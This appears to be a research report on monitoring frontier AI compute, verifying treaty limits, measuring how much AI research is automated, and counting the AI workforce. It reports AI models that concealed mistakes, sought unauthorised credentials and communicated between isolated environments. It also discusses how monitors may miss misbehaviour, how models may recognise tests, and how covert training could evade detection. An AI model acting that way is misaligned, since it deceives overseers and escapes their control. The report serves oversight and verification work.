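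Chip sales records can help trace computing power no matter what the building housing it looks like. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the world's most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly make several sites work as one. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

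That limit is not very reassuring, because a tenth of those chips would equal the example cluster, which passes 10^26 FLOP in 33 days. Sales records also list a chip's owner but not its location, and smugglers leave no records. The missing chips probably belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, but the records alone can't establish that.

A developer that rents its chips doesn't appear in the sales records. The cloud provider's records would show who rented the chips, as well as the number of chips and the rental time, which are two of the four numbers in the formula. Epoch AI can't see these contracts and often doesn't know who uses a site it has measured. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless it makes cloud providers check who their customers are. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap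 and Barten compared include such checks. A customer could still rent through shell companies or split its work among several providers, and knowing its name doesn't show what it is training.

Open-source intelligence, the systematic use of public information, has produced most of what outsiders know about data centres. The New York Times, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's sites in Mississippi. The great advantage of this method is that anyone can check the result. It fails where local governments don't put permits online or where a site is too small to make the news. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about using public sources to detect AI systems that escape human control. They concluded that such sources can only complement others, because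 many of the most telling traces, such as companies' internal logs, are private, as they are for secret development.

Espionage can reach those private traces. An intercepted message or a well-placed source could reveal what a project is for, which photographs don't show. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks intelligence gathering and whistleblowers would be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. But he thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. A government that finds a covert project may be unable to prove it to others without exposing its source. The draft treaty proposal makes a related point in favour of electricity data, which is less sensitive and so easier for governments to share.

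On-site inspection gives the strongest evidence, since inspectors can search rooms and count chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how an owner might cheat by putting chips in secret rooms, or by moving them during the inspection to an area already inspected. Inspectors would respond by comparing the building with its design documents, searching areas that supposedly hold no chips, and checking whatever leaves the site.

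All of this helps only if inspectors go to the right building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member country, and the host can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

### Would anyone notice a large secret project?

The argument that outsiders would notice starts from the claim that a frontier model needs a very large number of chips, which *The Closing Window* puts at 10,000 to 100,000. The main objection is that some research can be done on a small scale. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that developers had produced about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP. Eight chips in the worked example would do that much calculation in about four days.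 Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

This objection shows that a secret project could get a long way before it became visible, but not that it could finish. Half of the innovations needed more compute, and practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project to build a frontier model would still need a large run at the end. The premise is true today, but it gets weaker every year as efficiency gains make that final run smaller. AI systems that could do research themselves would weaken it further by removing the need for a large human team.

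The next assumption is that so many chips must leave a trail. This is the best-supported step in the argument, because so few companies make the chips and their parts. Smuggled chips are an exception, and governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement came into force. Chips would be harder still to track in a state with its own chip industry, since it could keep its production records secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, but a known factory could still falsify its records.

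Even if so many chips in one place are visible from above, a developer could spread the training over many places. OpenAI has already trained one model across several clusters. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI wasn't hiding, and it presumably had fast connections between a few very large sites. A secret project might need a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each, and each site would look like a hospital's cooling plant from above.

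However, dispersing chips lowers the fraction of peak performance they reach, because slow connections leave them waiting. If that fraction fell from 35% to 17.5%, the project would need 200,000 chips instead of 100,000 to finish in the same time. Dispersal therefore makes a project easier to find in sales records, even though it is harder to photograph. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that tracking chips from owner to owner could still work if a developer split its training among small clusters. To avoid both kinds of detection, a developer would have to disperse its chips and also buy them without leaving a trace.

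The final premise is that someone would put the evidence together in time. Large data centres take up to two years to build, so there is time to notice one, even if the run inside it would last only a few weeks. Few researchers could lead such a project, and their absence or an insider's report might also reveal it. But the premise depends on a secret project having a secret building. A company could do the same work at a publicly known data centre, among thousands of other jobs, and neither satellite images nor sales records would reveal it. For now, an unannounced frontier run seems more likely there than in a disguised warehouse, because the chips are already in place and nobody has to smuggle them.

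Outsiders would probably notice a new site with 100,000 chips or more, whoever built it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding one would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a capable state is trying to conceal them. Outsiders mostly can't be expected to notice sites with fewer than 10,000 chips, although a site with several thousand could still reach 10^25 FLOP within a few months.

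### Verifying an agreement between rival states

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing an international limit on AI development into three tasks: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They found that proposals for such a limit concentrate on monitored sites, and they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds fall. If it fails, the agreement will cover only the chips that each side chooses to declare.

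For the known sites, Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the other side verify as much of it as possible, and then shows that too few unverified hours remain for a forbidden run. In 90 days, the example cluster offers 216 million chip-hours. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 79 million of them, so to rule one out the operator would have to account for at least 137 million, or 63%. Ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP would mean accounting for 96%, and ruling out 10^24, the limit in the draft treaty, for 99.6%. An operator that used its chips more efficiently would need fewer hours for a forbidden run, so the real requirements would be higher.

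Accounting for computing hours is hard when neither side trusts the other. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides believe won't leak secrets. Another method, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users but not to join thousands of other chips in a training run. This method would need only minor changes to existing technology, and the operator wouldn't have to show anyone its code.

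Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded monitoring methods by how ready they were. Tracking chip shipments, periodically inspecting data centres and espionage all got the highest grade. Chips that report their own location got the lowest, meaning the method lacked even a working prototype. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommended that a consortium led jointly by a government agency and industry coordinate the building of one fully verifiable data centre and of shared sites where government, industry and nonprofits could test verification technology. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute abroad without cooperation, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

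The political obstacles may be as large as the technical ones. *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, even if nothing forbidden is happening there. If rivals trusted none of the monitoring methods, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors check that the chips stay off. That would work with today's technology, but it would end all permitted uses of those chips.

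## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems

Satellite images and sales records can show how many chips a company has, but not whether people or AI agents decide how to use them. Frontier developers now have their own models do much of their research work, and most of the evidence of this is in company logs. The developers publish figures on three quantities that readers often confuse: how much of the work AI systems do, how much faster the research goes, and how well people still oversee it.

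Suppose ten researchers hand all their coding to agents. AI systems then do far more of the team's work, but the research may barely speed up if the team mostly waits for experiments to finish. Oversight gets worse if nobody reads the agents' code, but it could improve if the researchers use the time they save to check results more carefully.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The paper proposes tracking the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people achieve. Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and a company may employ fewer people to check it. Automation can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees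 wouldn't accept.

### Ten times faster coding, 1.6 times faster research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 40 days of coding. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes 4 days, while the other work still takes 60. The project now takes 64 days, which makes it only about 1.6 times faster (100 ÷ 64). If coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days, making it about 1.7 times faster.

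Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not accelerated + accelerated share ÷ its speed-up)

The company would have to give agents about 56% of the work to double the pace of the whole project, if the agents are ten times faster at their part.

The law also means that the share of automated work is a poor guide to speed. If agents did 90% of the work in no time, the project would go ten times faster, and at 99% it would go a hundred times faster. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate almost everything and still depend on people for one activity, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that activity would barely change most metrics but could speed up research dramatically.

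The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they don't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees using Claude, the company's family of models, for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so it did not save four years of work.

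Faster work in one place also creates queues elsewhere. As Anthropic's staff produced more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups. In the table, "share" means how much of the work AI does and "pace" means how fast research goes.

| Metric | What someone records | Bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
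| **Experiments** | | | |
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | How well AI performs tasks such as reproducing a paper | Share, pace | Test tasks are tidier than real research and may leak into training data |
| 2. Comparison of teams | Results of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Share, pace, oversight | Results depend on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| 3. Oversight drills | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Oversight | The AI is following instructions, so its own inclinations stay unknown |
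| 4. Misalignment tests | How readily a model deceives, cheats or sabotages | Oversight | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Share, pace | Better data or larger training runs can also cause it |
| **Surveys** | | | |
| 6. Staff views | Speed-ups and time savings that researchers report | Share, pace, oversight | People misjudge their own productivity |
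| 7. AI in major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | Share, oversight | Staff may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| **Operational records** | | | |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, logged by software | Share, oversight | Hours don't measure attention or quality |
| 9. Defects in AI's work | Share of AI outputs with defects, by level of review | Oversight | Some defects surface late or never |
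| 10. Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work | Oversight | AI systems may evade detection |
| **Organisational data** | | | |
| 11. Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and the spread of their output | Share, pace, oversight | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
| 12. Use of compute | Division among training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Share | Customer demand also changes the division |
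| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Share | Bigger training runs and dearer chips also raise it |
| 14. Permissions | Actions that AI may take with or without human approval | Share, oversight | Staff may not follow the written rules |

### Experiments and surveys

Scores on research tasks can give early warning of automation, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can safely hand the task over to it. Most other metrics record automation that has already happened. Scores are also plentiful, because companies like to publish good ones.

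Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't measure how much faster real training would run. It is better evidence of the difference between models.

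Comparing AI with people takes more effort. In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and problems with a clear score suit agents that can try many things quickly. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

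Research also includes "messy" tasks, which have vague goals and no obvious measure of success. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting a research strategy when they wrote *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 CSET workshop. These tasks are the most likely to hold back full automation, and existing scores provide the least information about them.

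Anthropic has since tried to measure research judgement. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's actual step. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that newer models make better suggestions than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

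Surveys are cheap to run and can cover work that no benchmark includes. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because research by METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed developers down.

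Self-reports are more useful for comparisons. If staff in safety teams report smaller gains than staff who make models more capable, safety research may be falling behind, even if both groups exaggerate. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this difference and consider surveys one of the easiest ways to do it.

### Records and budgets

Company records can show what staff do rather than what they remember doing. If software logs showed researchers moving from four hours of coding a day to one hour of coding and three of checking agents' work, that would be strong evidence of automation. The three hours would also show how much effort goes into oversight. But the software would have to monitor employees' screens, which many would resent, and it couldn't tell whether they were reading code carefully.

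Records of defects give more direct evidence of whether oversight works. A company could take a random sample of AI-written code and experimental analyses, record how thoroughly people reviewed each item, and count the problems that emerged later. If defects become more common under the same level of review, the work needs more oversight. A low count is less informative, because reviewers who learned to spot human mistakes may miss the kinds that AI makes.

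Counts of subversion have the same weakness. Scripps News reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including models that concealed mistakes, sought credentials they weren't authorised to have, and communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated. If OpenAI discloses 12 incidents from the next six months, the models may be behaving worse or OpenAI may be looking harder. Oversight drills would help distinguish these explanations because they measure how many planted attempts the checks catch.

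Budgets are much easier to collect. The capital share is:

capital share = compute spending on research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff, with no other costs, has a capital share of 75%. If agents then replace a third of the payroll, staff costs fall to $1.33 billion and the share rises to 82%. But the share also rises to 82% if the company keeps all its staff and raises compute spending to $9 billion for a bigger training run. Higher chip prices would also raise the share without any change in who does the work.

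How a company divides its compute helps to tell these cases apart. If the extra spending goes to agents that its researchers use, automation is the likelier explanation. The company still has to separate those agents from models that serve customers, and if companies classify their computing jobs differently, their figures won't be comparable. Staff counts are also ambiguous, because a company may hire more researchers while agents make each one more valuable.

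### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published a detailed series called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model rated each task on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

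Claude "leads" a task at level AL4, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) defines as the AI doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "AI collaborates" or higher. Scripps News reported this last figure as work that involves Claude "in some capacity", a weaker claim that would also cover occasional help.

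The obvious weakness of the index is that Claude rated its own contribution. If it was too generous to AI, the true figure for August is below 26%. A constant bias would distort the steep rise since February less than the level, so the rise is more trustworthy. Even an accurate 26% wouldn't show how much Claude speeds up the work. If it were a share of working time, and Claude's part took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude's help with the rest of the work would increase the speed-up, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

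Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Software attributes lines to Claude, with some gaps, and the remainder includes code that other programs generated, so people typed less than 20%. The share also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Claude leads only about a quarter of the research, which is unsurprising because research involves much more than coding.

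Code volume is a worse measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone would make researchers more than twice as productive under several standard economic models. Some of his METR colleagues disagree.

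The 100-day project shows why the assumption matters. Its researchers finish 1.6 times as many projects and therefore write 1.6 times as much code. Engineers who produce eight times as much code must be doing far more work, doing different work, or writing longer code for the same result. The extra lines are worthless only in the last case, but the line count doesn't show which explanation is correct.

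In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. The claim is hard to check because OpenAI both defined the milestone and measured whether it had been reached. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI also tracks productivity, the speed of experiments, use of coding agents, and success and intervention rates for tasks of different lengths. If OpenAI kept publishing intervention rates for tasks of a fixed length, they would be more informative than the milestone, since readers could see whether agents need less help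 over time.

### Has research actually sped up?

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by less than twofold. Doubling matters because the company's safety policy sets a threshold at automation that would compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

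In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR would have preferred the wording "roughly two" to "less than two". That seems right, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

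METR published newer evidence on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and examining internal data, including unreleased models' scores. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

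Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the overall acceleration as 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, again with great uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one, it would have been about 1.2 times without that help. METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster than it is.

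The baseline also complicates any comparison with Anthropic's threshold, because the policy refers to 2018–2024 and METR used a later period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible curves to past data and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models. Acceleration is therefore not always a sign of automation, since a new training method can also speed up progress.

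Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That doesn't necessarily contradict METR's 1.9. If researchers' own work took half of a project's time and waiting for computers took the other half, making the researchers 12 times faster would make the project only 1.8 times faster. The polls may well be inflated too, but Amdahl's law predicts a large gap between how productive people feel and how fast models improve.

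An outsider who looked only at released models might have missed the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, thezvi writes that the public models could be consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.) Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of the company's system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and known risks.

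Readers cannot check much of this themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but he acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a separate analysis from the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's staff disagreed on some points. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

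METR's assessment is still the best evidence available, because METR saw data that no other outsider has described and reached a conclusion less favorable to Anthropic than the company's August statement. But it covers only Anthropic. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, agents at OpenAI may be saving time on research without getting better at it, or the two companies may be at different stages.

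### Why more data may not settle the argument

Participants in the CSET workshop expected very different things from the same evidence. Some used a productivity-multiplier model, in which AI does a growing share of the work and each improvement speeds up the next. Research could then accelerate explosively, or it could fizzle out if each improvement takes more effort than the last one saved. Others expected Amdahl's law to dominate, with the pace limited by human tasks such as planning research programmes. Still others thought progress would keep creating new jobs that only people could do, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie model.

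A chart of the share of work that is automated fits all the models of AI progress for years, because each side can explain away awkward results. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum, while those who expect slow progress reply that the easy tasks are always automated first.

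Some kinds of evidence would better distinguish the models. The expanding pie model would look more plausible if researchers kept taking on new kinds of work as agents took over the old kinds. The size and difficulty of the tasks that companies delegate would show whether AI was moving from coding towards choosing what to study. Evidence about bottlenecks would distinguish the models best. METR said that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge that finding. At the time of the workshop, outsiders depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, and METR's unusual access did not end that dependence. Toner and colleagues discuss making some disclosure compulsory, but their participants disagreed about how far to go.

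### Who still checks the work

Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how much oversight remains. One system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. According to IT之家, it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checks. Staff read about 50 of these, or one in 2,000.

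These numbers could mean that the agents behave well and are supervised efficiently, or that the monitor misses most problems. Only tests with planted misbehaviour could show which is true. AI can add to a company's capacity for oversight. Anthropic estimated that having Claude automatically review every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But it would have missed the rest, and one employee said that on bad days, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

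There is also no agreed point at which poor figures would oblige a company to stop. Companies' safety frameworks include thresholds for research automation, but these describe what models can do or their effect on progress. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, describes a model that gives every researcher the equivalent of a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed values of its published automation metrics that would trigger limits. A rise in the share of work that Claude leads from 26% to 60%, for instance, would not automatically require any action.

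Setting such values would be difficult. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could draw effective red lines. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the abstract danger.

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues therefore proposed testing people instead of setting a limit on automation. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a contribution, which might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method. It can consist of hundreds of code changes by hundreds of agents, as long as someone directed the work and accepted the result. The people responsible then explain it to the auditors without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. They have to show:

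- a deep understanding of the design, of how the implementation behaves and of the process that produced it
- good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis
- only as much knowledge of the model's inner workings as is usual in the industry

For every key aspect, at least one of the people responsible must have the required knowledge, though no one person has to know everything. If they fail, they must stop developing the contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release models, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Staff could appeal.

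The case for audits rests partly on experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it didn't make them significantly more efficient on average. Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. This evidence is weaker, because reviewers may sensibly comment less on routine code, and frontier developers may work differently from open-source projects.

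An audit doesn't prove that a contribution is safe, since people can understand a dangerous change perfectly well. Staff who crammed for the examination would still have to learn what their agents had done, which would serve the purpose. A bigger problem is that auditors can examine only a sample. If 10% of a company's contributions were badly understood, 50 random audits would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, however many contributions the agents produced. If only 1% were, the chance would be about 40%. Audits would be good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single badly understood change to an important training run unless the auditors chose that run deliberately.

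## Counting the people who do the work

A comprehension audit needs the names of the people responsible for a piece of research. Governments may want a much longer list, because people who can build a frontier model take that knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. Nobody has a good count of these people, partly because nobody agrees on whom to include.

### Who counts

AI development depends on researchers who devise methods, engineers who write and run the code, and testers who look for faults. It also depends on data labellers, who tag images, write example answers or rank a model's outputs so that models can learn from them. Many labellers work for contractors and are not on the developer's payroll.

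Suppose a developer employs 100 researchers, 300 engineers and 50 testers, and a contractor supplies 2,000 labellers who each work five hours a week. The developer has 100 AI workers if we count only researchers, 450 if we include engineers and testers, and 2,450 if we also include labellers. The labellers' 10,000 hours a week equal the work of 250 full-time people, so the last total falls to 700 in full-time equivalents.

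Agents make this count harder. Anthropic reports about 30,000 of them running at once on one internal platform. The company had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so that platform alone runs nearly six agents per employee. The ratio means little because one agent may work for a minute and another all day, and an engineer can start a thousand copies and stop them an hour later.

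The number of employees is also a weaker guide to output than it used to be. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's figure for the second quarter was eight times, but that was for the typical engineer, and a few very heavy users of agents can raise an average far above the typical level. Staff numbers still help us learn who knows how to build these systems, where those people work, and how many could report a problem.

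### 298 firms in Texas

Official statistics usually sort workers by their employer's industry. In February 2024, Texas applied a new federal industry code for AI and found 298 firms with 1,021 workers, according to Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg in *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*. That is about 3.4 workers per firm, yet Lane ranks Texas fifth in the country for AI research in a separate paper.

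An industry code describes a firm's main business. If an oil company employs 50 machine learning specialists, it is still coded as an oil company, so a count of AI workers based on industry codes leaves out all 50.

At the other extreme, Lane and colleagues also report early results suggesting that public investment in AI research affects more than 36 million American workers, in 18 sectors from manufacturing to finance. This figure seems to include everyone in industries where some firms employ AI researchers, and most of those people do no AI work themselves. It is no better than the Texas figure as a count of the AI workforce.

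### Following people instead of firms

Lane and colleagues follow AI researchers, so they do not need to define an AI firm. They start from a suggestion in a long-running Stanford study that AI can be defined by what AI researchers do.

One method starts with people who present at major AI conferences. Lane says that AI vocabulary changes quickly, so keyword searches become outdated, while people who work in the field tend to stay in it. The next step is to look these people up in UMETRICS, a University of Michigan database that records whom research grants pay. This identified 3,143 lead researchers on grants from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. Payment records linked them to more than 46,000 other people, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. Many of these people may never write a paper, so a count of authors would miss them.

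The last step is to match the names with state employment records, which show where people went to work and what they earned. Ohio is piloting this. If firms pay former AI trainees more than similar workers, the difference gives a rough idea of what their knowledge is worth.

The method has large gaps. UMETRICS covers about 41% of federal research spending at universities, and it misses anyone who never worked on a grant at a participating university, including many people who learned on the job at a company. A graduate who leaves Ohio for a laboratory in California also disappears from Ohio's records. The method would also count a student who once spent a summer on an AI grant and now works in insurance. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the records raise confidentiality problems and that people could game the new measures, but expect employment and pay to be harder to game than publications.

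The approach is good for tracing what happens to publicly funded expertise, but much less useful for counting the staff of frontier developers, which recruit worldwide and are concentrated in a few places.

### Author lists and company filings

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, includes estimates of the number of relevant people under several definitions.

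| Who counts | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to building frontier models | Hundreds | Common opinion; the head of one Amazon laboratory put the number he would trust with a huge compute budget at under 150 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Author lists, plus an allowance for companies without them |
| People at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
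| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company staff numbers |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of online courses and software sites |

The 5,000 figure starts from the contributors whom companies named when they released six models. Google named 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, Meta 559 for Llama 3, and OpenAI 470 for GPT-5. Three Chinese developers named between 168 and 199 each. The total is 2,708, so nearly half of the 5,000 is an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't give enough detail. The lists also come from different years, so someone who changed employer could appear twice.

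The treaty's estimate is probably now too low. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and now has more than five times as many. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* carried a Financial Times report from March 2026 that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000, though Reuters could not verify it. If OpenAI reaches its target, the two companies will have more than 13,000 employees. These headcounts don't separate technical staff from salespeople, so they can't replace the treaty's estimate.

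Anthropic's number comes from the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It is more reliable than the OpenAI figure because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors, a risk that anonymous sources usually don't face.

Company accounts can also show where people work. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them. An average can hide fast growth, because a company that grew steadily from 60 people to 160 would also average 110. The cost is an even worse guide to the amount of work, since much of it is share awards, whose value depends on how investors value OpenAI.

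### Profiles and job advertisements

Professional profiles include people who write no papers and whose employers file no public accounts. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) uses LinkedIn to estimate how many machine learning researchers work at IT consultancies. The team found 403 firms that offered machine learning services, with 3.27 million employees in total. Two people rated 585 CVs by hand, and the team tested keyword filters and language models against those ratings. The final method identified 79% of the qualified people and rejected 92.6% of the others.

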